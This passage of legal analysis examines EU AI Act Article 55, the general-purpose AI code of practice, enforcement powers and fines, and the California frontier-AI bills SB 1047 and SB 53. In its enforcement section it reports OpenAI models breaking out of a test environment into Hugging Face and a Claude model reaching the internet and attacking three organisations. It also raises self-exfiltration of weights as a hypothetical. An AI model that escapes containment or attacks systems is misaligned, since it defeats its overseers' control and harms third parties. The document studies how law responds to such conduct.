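**Assess and mitigate.** The AI Office can prove a failure to assess in much the same way, from a safety file that ignores an obvious risk. A failure to mitigate is harder to prove, because "mitigate" ordinarily means to make less severe.

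Suppose a model gives usable advice on making a toxin in 40 of 100 test attempts. Its provider adds a filter that lowers the figure to 30, then releases the model. Has the provider complied by reducing the risk by a quarter?

Article 55 does not specify how far a provider must reduce risk, since it contains no number and no adjective such as "acceptable" or "sufficient". Lawmakers included such standards elsewhere. Article 9, on high-risk systems, requires measures that leave a remaining risk "judged to be acceptable", and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. A provider could argue that lawmakers deliberately left such words out of Article 55, and that any real reduction is enough.

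The AI Office could reasonably reply that Article 56 requires measures in the codes to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of their severity and probability. A cheap filter that leaves 30 dangerous answers in 100 looks disproportionately weak given the possibility of mass poisoning. The law also aims for a high level of protection, and a duty that a token gesture could satisfy would do little to achieve that. A court would probably read some standard of adequacy into "mitigate". But the AI Office would have to persuade the court what that standard was and show that the provider fell below it. This would be much easier if the provider had done nothing or its filter did not work.

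Providers must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. These duties are the easiest to enforce, but they are limited by the definition of "serious incident", which covers malfunctions of an AI *system* that lead to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental-rights law. If a model tries to copy itself out of a test environment and fails, the provider can say that there was no serious incident to report because nobody was harmed.

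This point requires the provider to report possible corrective measures, but not to carry them out. Any duty to carry them out has to come from the word "mitigate".

Article 55(1) requires providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Ensure" suggests a duty of result, but the required result is only adequate protection. If hackers steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the AI Office still has to show that the protection was inadequate. In the Bulgarian tax agency case, the GDPR placed the burden of proof on the agency, but Article 55(1) has no such clause. The nearest equivalent is in Article 55(2), which concerns the code of practice.

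### How a voluntary text acquires legal effect

Nobody has to sign the code of practice. Three provisions make it matter anyway.

Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes that cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Until a harmonised standard is published, providers may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, under Article 53(4) for all general-purpose models and Article 55(2) for those with systemic risk. Providers that do not adhere to an approved code "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

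Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. If the AI Office asks how the company mitigates systemic risks, the company can show that it follows the code's measures. This is evidence of compliance but does not create a presumption of it, so the AI Office may still find a breach. Such a finding would be awkward for the Commission if the company had followed every measure in a code that the Commission itself had found adequate, and a court would want a good explanation.

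Breaking a commitment in the code does not in itself infringe the Act, because no article requires signatories to keep their commitments. To establish an infringement, the AI Office would have to show that the same conduct also breached Article 53 or 55. This would often not be difficult. If a company promised to test for a risk and then did not, the broken promise would help the AI Office make its case.

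A company that refuses to sign the code has the same duties under Article 55(1), but must also demonstrate its alternative means of compliance. The verb "demonstrate", from Parliament's Article 28b, therefore survived only for providers outside the code. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It added that they could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The code thus serves as the basis for comparison even for companies that reject it, although the law requires their means of compliance to be "adequate", not identical to the code's.

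The wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2) is flawed. Providers must show alternative means of compliance if they do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. Read literally, this applies even to the code's signatories, because no such standard exists. The December draft mentioned only the code. Whoever added the reference to standards presumably meant "and", because otherwise the permission to rely on codes would be pointless.

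Very large online platforms and search engines can also cite recital 118, which keeps a sentence from the December draft. The recital concerns models built into these services, which already have to manage systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. It states that the corresponding duties of the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant new risks emerge. No article repeats this, so under the case law on recitals a platform can use the sentence to support an interpretation but cannot claim the presumption as a right.

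Article 56(9) gave companies a reason to cooperate in the drafting. If no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could set common rules by implementing act. These rules would have bound every provider, including those that refused to take part. The verb was "may", so the threat depended on the Commission's willingness to carry it out.

### Writing the code

The AI Office appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. They produced three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second.

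Companies also had their own workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave model developers better access than anyone else. The Act had already given providers a larger role. Under Article 56(3), the AI Office may invite them to "participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". But a code that no developer would sign had little value, and the developers knew most about whether a proposed test was feasible.

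#### An acceptable level of risk

Article 55 requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks but does not say how far they must reduce them. The third draft of the code filled this gap by having signatories adopt a framework to keep the risks "within acceptable levels". They would define acceptance criteria in advance, compare their test results with them, and use the comparison "to inform the decision" whether to proceed with a model.

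The final code, published on 10 July 2025, is firmer on this last point. Signatories promise to proceed with development, release or use only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and describe their reasoning in a report to the AI Office when they put the model on the market.

In the toxin example, a signatory could no longer just point out that 30 is less than 40. It would have to state beforehand what figure it considered acceptable, and why. But the company still chooses that figure. If it had chosen 35, the release would meet its own criterion, and the AI Office would have to challenge the criterion itself. A limit of 5 would make the company's own document the best evidence against it. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise setting lenient limits, which is a weakness of any system that holds companies to standards they write for themselves.

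The chairs also decided against key performance indicators, which are numerical measures of whether a commitment is working. Article 56(4) mentions such indicators, but only "as appropriate". Without them, outsiders will find it harder to compare signatories.

#### Which risks a signatory must always assess

The final code names four systemic risks that every signatory with a model in this class must assess:

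- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and assess any they find to be systemic. The company therefore makes the first decision about whether any of these other risks must be assessed.

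The first draft, in November 2024, had a longer list of risks that also included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks for providers to consider. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission, together with Carme Artigas, who had led the Council's side for Spain. They argued that lawmakers had agreed to cover risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code could not make assessing those risks optional.

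They were right that a code cannot narrow the law. The third draft itself provides that the absence of a specific measure "does not absolve" providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A signatory that ignored a real systemic risk of discrimination would breach Article 55 even if it had fully complied with the code. But the legal case for putting discrimination on the compulsory list was weaker than for the other risks, because discrimination is less clearly specific to the most advanced models.

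A signatory that never examines loss of control breaks a written commitment, so it can hardly still argue that the danger is too speculative to examine.

#### Other changes of wording

The number of commitments for the most capable models fell from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final code. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments, but some requirements changed in substance.

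The third draft's security provisions referred to a published benchmark, the third of five security levels defined by the American research organisation RAND. The final code lets each company define its own security goal, as long as that goal covers insiders as well as outside attackers not backed by a state. An official checking a company's defences therefore has to start from the company's own description, rather than comparing them with RAND's as the draft would have allowed.

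The final code is more precise than the Act about reporting incidents. It replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. It also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer. The Act's definition of an incident might not cover that event if nobody was hurt.

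Outside testing was one of the points companies fought hardest. Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, criticised it in February 2025, along with the copyright provisions. The final code keeps independent external evaluation but allows exceptions, for example where the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Companies could use the second exception widely, since few organisations can test models at this level.

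### Who signed and who refused

The Commission and the AI Board approved the code through adequacy decisions on 1 August 2025, as Kaminski and Selbst record, and the duties began to apply the next day. The first list of signatories, from the same month, had about two dozen names. These included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many small companies whose models were far below the systemic-risk class.

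Some companies signed the code despite having reservations. In announcing Google's signature, Walker warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Google was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Mistral signed too, though its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that July in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act.

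Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, acceptance criteria or a five-day deadline. A defender of the code would answer that "assess and mitigate" has to be turned into specific steps, and that a company that disliked the steps in the code was free to propose others. Meta was still bound by every duty in Article 55 after it refused, and had to propose its own way of meeting them.

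xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected that other parts of the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Article 56(7) allows providers of less capable models to sign up to the basic duties alone, but it does not mention signing the safety part and leaving out the rest. Nothing prohibits it either. The Commission accepted the partial signature and said that xAI would have to show by other means how it complied on transparency and copyright.

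No major Chinese developer appeared on the first list. The absence of Chinese developers may cause the AI Office more difficulty than Meta's, because a company with few staff or assets in Europe is harder to question, whichever article it has breached.

### What the Omnibus changed about approval

The 2024 text also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union", but did not explain what general validity meant. It could have meant that an approved code set the standard for every provider, including those that had not signed it, or merely confirmed that national authorities everywhere should accept the code as evidence. The Commission appears never to have used this power. The adequacy decisions of August 2025 were a different and less formal step.

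The European Parliament and Council removed the power in July 2026. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The AI Office and the Board previously made this assessment together, so the change reduces national governments' role from joint decision-making to advice.

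Recital 41 of the amendment explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so formal approval is unnecessary. This was already the better reading of the 2024 text, and a signatory's lawyer will now find it very hard to argue otherwise.

The amendment left references to an approved code of practice in place, although the procedure for approving a code no longer exists. Article 53(4) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved code of practice", according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated version dated 27 July 2026. Article 55(2), which the Omnibus did not amend, uses the same words.

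A company that had refused to sign would gain nothing by arguing that it cannot be at fault for staying outside an approved code when none exists. If no code counts as approved, then no provider adheres to an approved code, and every provider must demonstrate adequate means of compliance. Signatories can use the code to do so, because the first sentence of each paragraph lets them rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56" and does not mention approval. The company that refused would still have to produce its own means of compliance.

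The European Commission reads "approved" as "assessed as adequate". In its general questions and answers on the Act, it says that providers can use a code "assessed as adequate" or "alternative adequate means". Recital 41 supports this reading, although it cites Article 54(2), which covers the tasks of a foreign provider's representative in the EU. The intended reference is evidently Article 55(2). The mistake has no legal effect, because signatories' right to rely on the code comes from Article 55(2) itself.

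## Start dates, penalties and who can enforce

Article 55 of the AI Act has bound the providers of the most capable models since 2 August 2025, whether or not they signed the code of practice. But for the first year the Commission could not investigate a provider that ignored the article, order it to make changes or fine it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A few words in Article 113, the Act's last article, caused the delay. Start dates, transitional rules and penalties usually come near the end of a law, and they can leave a firmly worded duty without effect for years.

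### Entry into force and application

A law enters into force when it becomes part of the legal order, and it applies when people have to comply with it. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but no company had to do anything under it that day. The date mattered mainly to the institutions. For example, it started the five-year period in which the Commission can adopt delegated acts.

Article 113 of the EU AI Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with exceptions. The prohibitions applied from February 2025. The rules on general-purpose models and the chapter on penalties followed in August 2025, except for Article 101, which sets the fines for model providers. The Commission's powers to investigate these providers also did not apply until August 2026, because they are in a chapter that the exceptions do not cover.

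When chapters of a law start on different dates, a duty can apply before anyone can punish a breach. The EU AI Act's prohibitions applied from February 2025, but no authority could fine a company under the Act for breaking them until August. The Commission pointed out in guidelines that victims could ask a national court for an injunction in the meantime.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act began to apply in August 2026, because lawmakers postponed only parts of the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an employer can argue that Article 86 does not cover decisions based on its hiring tools.

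### Systems already on the market

Under the version of Article 111 that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems sold before the start date only if the systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Recital 39 extends this exemption to copies sold after the start date. A company that lawfully sold "at least one individual unit" before then may keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same.

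Suppose a company makes a tool that ranks job applicants. The high-risk duties for such tools start on 2 December 2027.

| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2027 | The company sells one copy to one employer | The design qualifies for the exemption |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk duties start | The company can keep selling the tool without meeting them |
| 3 December 2027 | A rival sells the first copy of a similar tool | The rival must comply in full |
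| March 2030 | A bank buys an unchanged copy of the first tool | Neither the company nor the bank has high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for systems intended for public authorities passes | A version made for public job centres must now comply |
| June 2031 | The company adds scoring of video interviews | The new version must comply in full |

A single sale can therefore exempt a design for years, which gives companies a reason to sell at least one copy before December 2027. The exemption also covers the bank, because the Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers. The bank therefore has no duty under Article 26 to tell its employees about the tool, and a rejected applicant has no right under Article 86 to an explanation. Article 5's prohibitions and the GDPR still apply.

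The one-unit rule appears only in the recital. Article 111 refers to "systems" that companies have placed on the market, and EU product law normally applies to each item separately. A refrigerator sold in 2030 must meet the 2030 rules, even if the same model first went on sale in 2025. An authority could argue that each copy of the ranking tool is a separate system. But "system" can also mean a design, which suits software better. Under *Deutsches Milch-Kontor*, a court may use a recital to choose between two tenable meanings, so the company probably has the better argument.

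Disputes are more likely to be about what counts as a significant change. A recital of the 2024 Act equates the term with "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change that the provider had not planned in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system never went through that assessment, so its provider cannot easily claim to have planned the change. Retraining a hiring tool every year on new CVs might end its exemption if it affects accuracy or bias. The exemption will probably last longer for AI in lifts than for AI in offices, because few companies will want to sell the same hiring software for ten years.

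Article 111 sets no final date for high-risk systems in private use to comply, but it is stricter with other products. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027. Providers of image and text generators already on sale in August 2026 had until 2 December that year to start marking their output. After these deadlines, the duties apply to old and new products alike.

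### Which breaches can lead to a fine

Article 99 sets three levels of fines (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). Article 101 adds a separate rule for model providers.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
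| Duties listed in Article 99(4) | €15 million or 3% | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% | Commission |
| Other duties, such as those in Articles 4, 27 and 86 | Set by national law | National authorities |
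| The same duties, for systems the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% | AI Office |

The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two figures. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure. The 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps", except for prohibited practices. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the amendment cut the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties from €15 million to €3 million, but left it at €35 million for a prohibited practice.

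#### Duties missing from the list

Article 99(4) works as a list of other articles. It covers the duties of providers of high-risk systems in Article 16, those of importers, distributors and certification bodies, those of deployers in Article 26, and the transparency duties in Article 50. Several duties are missing:

- Article 4, on AI literacy
- Article 27, which requires public bodies, certain banks and some other deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights
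- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems
- Article 86, on explanations

The gap matters less for Article 73 because Article 16 requires a quality management system that includes a procedure for reporting incidents. A provider without such a procedure therefore breaches a listed duty.

Lawmakers seem to have deliberately left Articles 4 and 27 out of the list in Article 99(4). In July 2026 they rewrote Article 4, changed two paragraphs of Article 27 and added an entry to the list, on suppliers' duty to help companies that build high-risk systems from their products. They could have added Articles 4 and 27 at the same time.

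A duty still binds even if the Act sets no specific fine for breaching it. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for "any infringement" of the Act by operators, and since the amendment it expressly mentions administrative fines among the possible measures. These penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but the Act sets no amount. One country could therefore fine a bank €1 million for giving its staff no AI training, while its neighbour provides only for a warning. If a national parliament has not legislated for penalties, the authority there cannot fine the bank, because a fine needs a basis in law.

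Article 27 is weaker still, because most of the bodies it applies to are public, and each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined. A ministry that skips the assessment might face only an order to carry it out. A person harmed by the system could perhaps also cite the missing assessment in court as evidence of carelessness.

The 2026 amendment is harsher on companies that the AI Office supervises. Article 75c lets the Office fine them for breaching any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". A company that runs a chatbot on its own model and trains none of its staff therefore risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. The bank in the earlier example breached the same sentence of Article 4 but risks only the penalty in its national law.

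### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2026 the AI Office has had formal powers over providers of general-purpose models. It may request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risks, impose fines and, in serious cases, request that a provider restrict or recall the model (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

A weak verb such as "request" can create an enforceable duty if a penalty clause refers to it. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request for information or a measure requested under Article 93.

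Under the same amendment's new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, such as a developer's own chatbot, and AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The first group has exceptions, including systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. National authorities cannot act against the providers of systems reserved for the Office, but they can send it a reasoned request. The Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not.

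Articles 75a to 75d set out the procedure. Officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They need a judge's permission where national law requires it, but the judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary. The Office "may" open an investigation. If it finds a breach, it "shall" adopt a decision establishing the breach and "may" add a fine. A company can therefore challenge a decision in court, but outsiders cannot easily force the Office to open an investigation.

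The Office can also impose daily payments until a company obeys, up to "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. If "average daily" applies to both income and turnover, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would pay at most about €1.4 million a day. If it applies only to income, the limit would be €500 million a day. Lawmakers surely meant the lower figure, and a court would probably read the clause that way.

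#### Binding commitments

Under Article 75b, a company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding by decision. Suppose the Office suspects that a chatbot does not make clear enough that users are talking to a machine. The provider denies this but offers to show a notice at the start of every conversation within 60 days. If the Office makes this commitment binding and the provider misses the deadline, the provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Office then has to prove only that the notice was missing and no longer has to show that the old design breached Article 50.

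A promise in the code of practice has no such effect. The drawback of a binding commitment is that the Office closes the case without establishing a breach, so victims have no finding to rely on in court. The Office may reopen the case if the company breaks the commitment or gave misleading information, or if the facts change materially. For models with systemic risk, Article 93 already allowed the Commission to make commitments binding.

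### Complaints and private lawsuits

Anyone who thinks a company has breached the Act may complain to the responsible market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to investigate it, and Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to an answer or to a court review if the authority does not act. For general-purpose models, Article 89 gives a formal right to complain only to companies that build on them.

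The GDPR gives individuals considerably more.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to an authority | The authority must investigate as far as appropriate and report the outcome | The authority must take it into account |
| If the authority does nothing | The complainant can go to court after three months | No specific remedy |
| Lawsuit against the company | Article 79 grants a right to a judicial remedy | No general right |
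| Compensation | Article 82 covers material and non-material damage | No provision |

The AI Act does not exclude private lawsuits. Some provisions of an EU regulation have direct effect, which means that individuals can rely on them in a national court. To have direct effect, a provision must be clear and unconditional enough for a judge to apply. In *Muñoz* (2002), a case about the labelling of table grapes, the Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to sue a competitor for breaching an EU regulation on quality standards. It reasoned that such lawsuits make the rules more effective.

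The ban on building facial recognition databases from scraped images is probably clear enough to give individuals a right, and so is the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Article 55 is a much harder case because it leaves the required level of mitigation open and protects the public in general, so a judge may doubt that it gives any individual a right. National law also decides which remedies are available. German law, for example, allows damages for breach of a statute only if the statute is meant to protect people like the claimant.

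Approved bodies, such as consumer organisations, can also sue on behalf of consumers, because Article 110 added the AI Act to the EU directive on representative actions. This does not help job applicants or benefit claimants, who are not acting as consumers.

#### The withdrawn liability directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier. Claimants would still have had to sue under national law and prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, such as one in the AI Act, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's harmful output. That link is often the hardest to prove, because outsiders cannot see why a system produced a particular result.

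The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let private claimants enforce the AI Act's duties indirectly, even where no authority acted. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of fault, and a court must presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage suffered. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so an applicant rejected by a biased ranking tool could not use it.

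### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office began cautiously. In answers to common questions, the European Commission said it preferred to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and might use formal powers where these were insufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 101 makes no such distinction for models, so a model provider that ignored a simple request would risk a fine.

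Two incidents tested the Office before its powers began. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

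Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The first claim was true of the Commission's powers over models but not of the whole Act, since most high-risk duties had not started. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

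According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by early December the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. No authority appears to have imposed a fine under the AI Act yet.

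National enforcement has made less progress. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to the Yicai article, which cites Parliament's research service. Some others may have chosen authorities without taking this step, but their companies and citizens could not yet be sure whom to contact.

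### Do capacity and political will matter more than wording?

This record supports the objection to focusing on the wording of laws that an authority with no staff cannot enforce a well-drafted duty, and one that fears a political dispute may not want to. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in its first months will decide whether providers take the code of practice seriously. The missed deadline for national authorities is stronger evidence. That duty names the member states, uses "shall" and has a fixed date, yet most governments had not completed the notification seven months later.

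The objection is right that good wording still needs an authority to enforce it, but wording also limits what even a determined authority can do, and the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could depend on it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines that as testing outside a laboratory or simulation, and both companies had meant to test inside one.

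The Commission's best argument is probably that the escapes are evidence that the providers failed to assess or mitigate the risks of models they already sold. If the escaped models were unreleased and unrelated to any product on the market, more staff would not solve the problem.

Article 55 already applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Article 101, which gives the Commission the power to impose fines, did not apply until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine conduct that ended before that date. The Commission could reply that lawmakers had published both articles in 2024, so the company knew what to expect. Its case would be stronger if it could show that inadequate safeguards remained in place after 2 August.

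Wording also affects how much capacity an authority needs to enforce an obligation. One official can check whether a provider has documented its adversarial testing. But under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only after the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. That evaluation depends on the 36 people in the evaluation unit.

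A law can help outsiders overcome an authority's reluctance. Ireland's data protection authority planned to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but not to fine it. The GDPR's procedure for settling disputes between authorities let other countries' regulators object, and their joint board instructed Ireland to impose a fine. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023. The case grew out of a complaint by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. The AI Act gives complainants few comparable ways to press an inactive authority.

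In 2026, lawmakers tried to secure the AI Office's capacity through a new Article 64(3), which provides that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". The article does not say who must allocate them, and it applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". Only recital 29 names the Commission as responsible. If the next EU budget contains no money for more evaluators, it will be hard to show that anyone has breached Article 64(3).

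## Frontier AI statutes in California and New York, and the federal voluntary framework

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify by how much. American state legislators have tried two ways of settling how much is required. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act set a legal standard of safety for a court to apply. California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act leave the standard to each company, which must write, publish and follow its own safety plan. The governors of both states preferred the self-written plan.

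### SB 1047: from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its later versions covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

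The bill's test for a safe model changed twice. In early drafts, the test was whether the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) changed this to "reasonable assurance", and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

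A developer can take care without being able to give much assurance, because care depends on its conduct and assurance depends on the evidence about the model. Suppose no existing test can show whether a model could help someone design a pathogen. A developer that ran every available test would have struggled to write a lawful safety protocol under the June text, but probably would have complied with the August text. The amendment therefore moved the bill closer to a duty of effort. Calvin defended the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He argued that developers cannot foresee every harm, and that "reasonable care" is the most common standard in tort law, the law on compensation for injuries.

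The final text also listed three factors for courts to treat as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar developers. Without the words "not conclusive", a developer could have defended a poor protocol by showing that its competitors' protocols were just as poor.

The version that the California Legislature passed kept one stricter sentence, under which a developer "shall not" release a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. This sentence does not mention care, so a developer that tested diligently and missed the danger could still have breached it. The developer's best argument would have been that the risk was small. The passed version no longer included an earlier ban on starting to train such a model. Draft amendments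 in a June analysis by the California Assembly strike out that ban.

### Penalties before harm, and the dropped agency

The June text allowed a civil penalty for any violation from 2026, but allowed injunctions only in response to death, injury, theft, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety. The August amendments limited penalties to violations that caused harm of this kind or posed an imminent risk to public safety, and removed the special condition on injunctions. Calvin points out that even without that condition, Californian courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

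As a result, the state's attorney general could not normally have fined a developer for failing to write a safety protocol. The attorney general could have asked a judge to order the developer to write one, but would have had to show that its absence threatened irreparable harm. After a disaster, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million, plus damages.

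The June text also required a senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected to this "potential criminal liability" and called the bill's requirements vague and impractical. In August the certificate became a "statement of compliance". According to Calvin, existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied to the statement.

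The June text would have created a Frontier Model Division to review the certificates, publish findings and advise the attorney general on possible violations. The August amendments removed the division and gave three of its tasks to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen this work, but thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that the guidance was not mandatory. Calvin does not list advising the attorney general on violations among the transferred tasks. The attorney general would have had to rely more on the bill's required annual outside audits and on whistleblowers.

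Under the delegation, the figures in the statute continued to apply if the agency failed to set new thresholds by January 2027. In this respect, the delegation was better than the EU's transfer of machinery, which has no such fallback.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to Tech Policy Press, and the Senate passed it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

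In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not criticise "reasonable care" or the penalties, and even called for "severe consequences for bad actors" that are "clear and enforceable".

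The objection to compute thresholds is fair, and it also applies to the EU's threshold. But a year after the veto, Newsom signed a law with the same threshold as the bill he had rejected. The new law dropped the bill's ban on unreasonable risk and its standard of care, which Newsom had not criticized in his veto message.

### SB 53 and the self-written duty

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. An official analysis for the California Assembly calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

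Its central duty is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which is a document about how it handles catastrophic risks. Each verb does separate work:

- "Write" means that a company without a framework is in breach, however safe its models are.
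- "Publish" lets employees, competitors and journalists compare the company's promises with what it does.
- "Implement" requires the company to set up the procedures it describes.
- "Comply with" turns each promise in the document into a legal duty.

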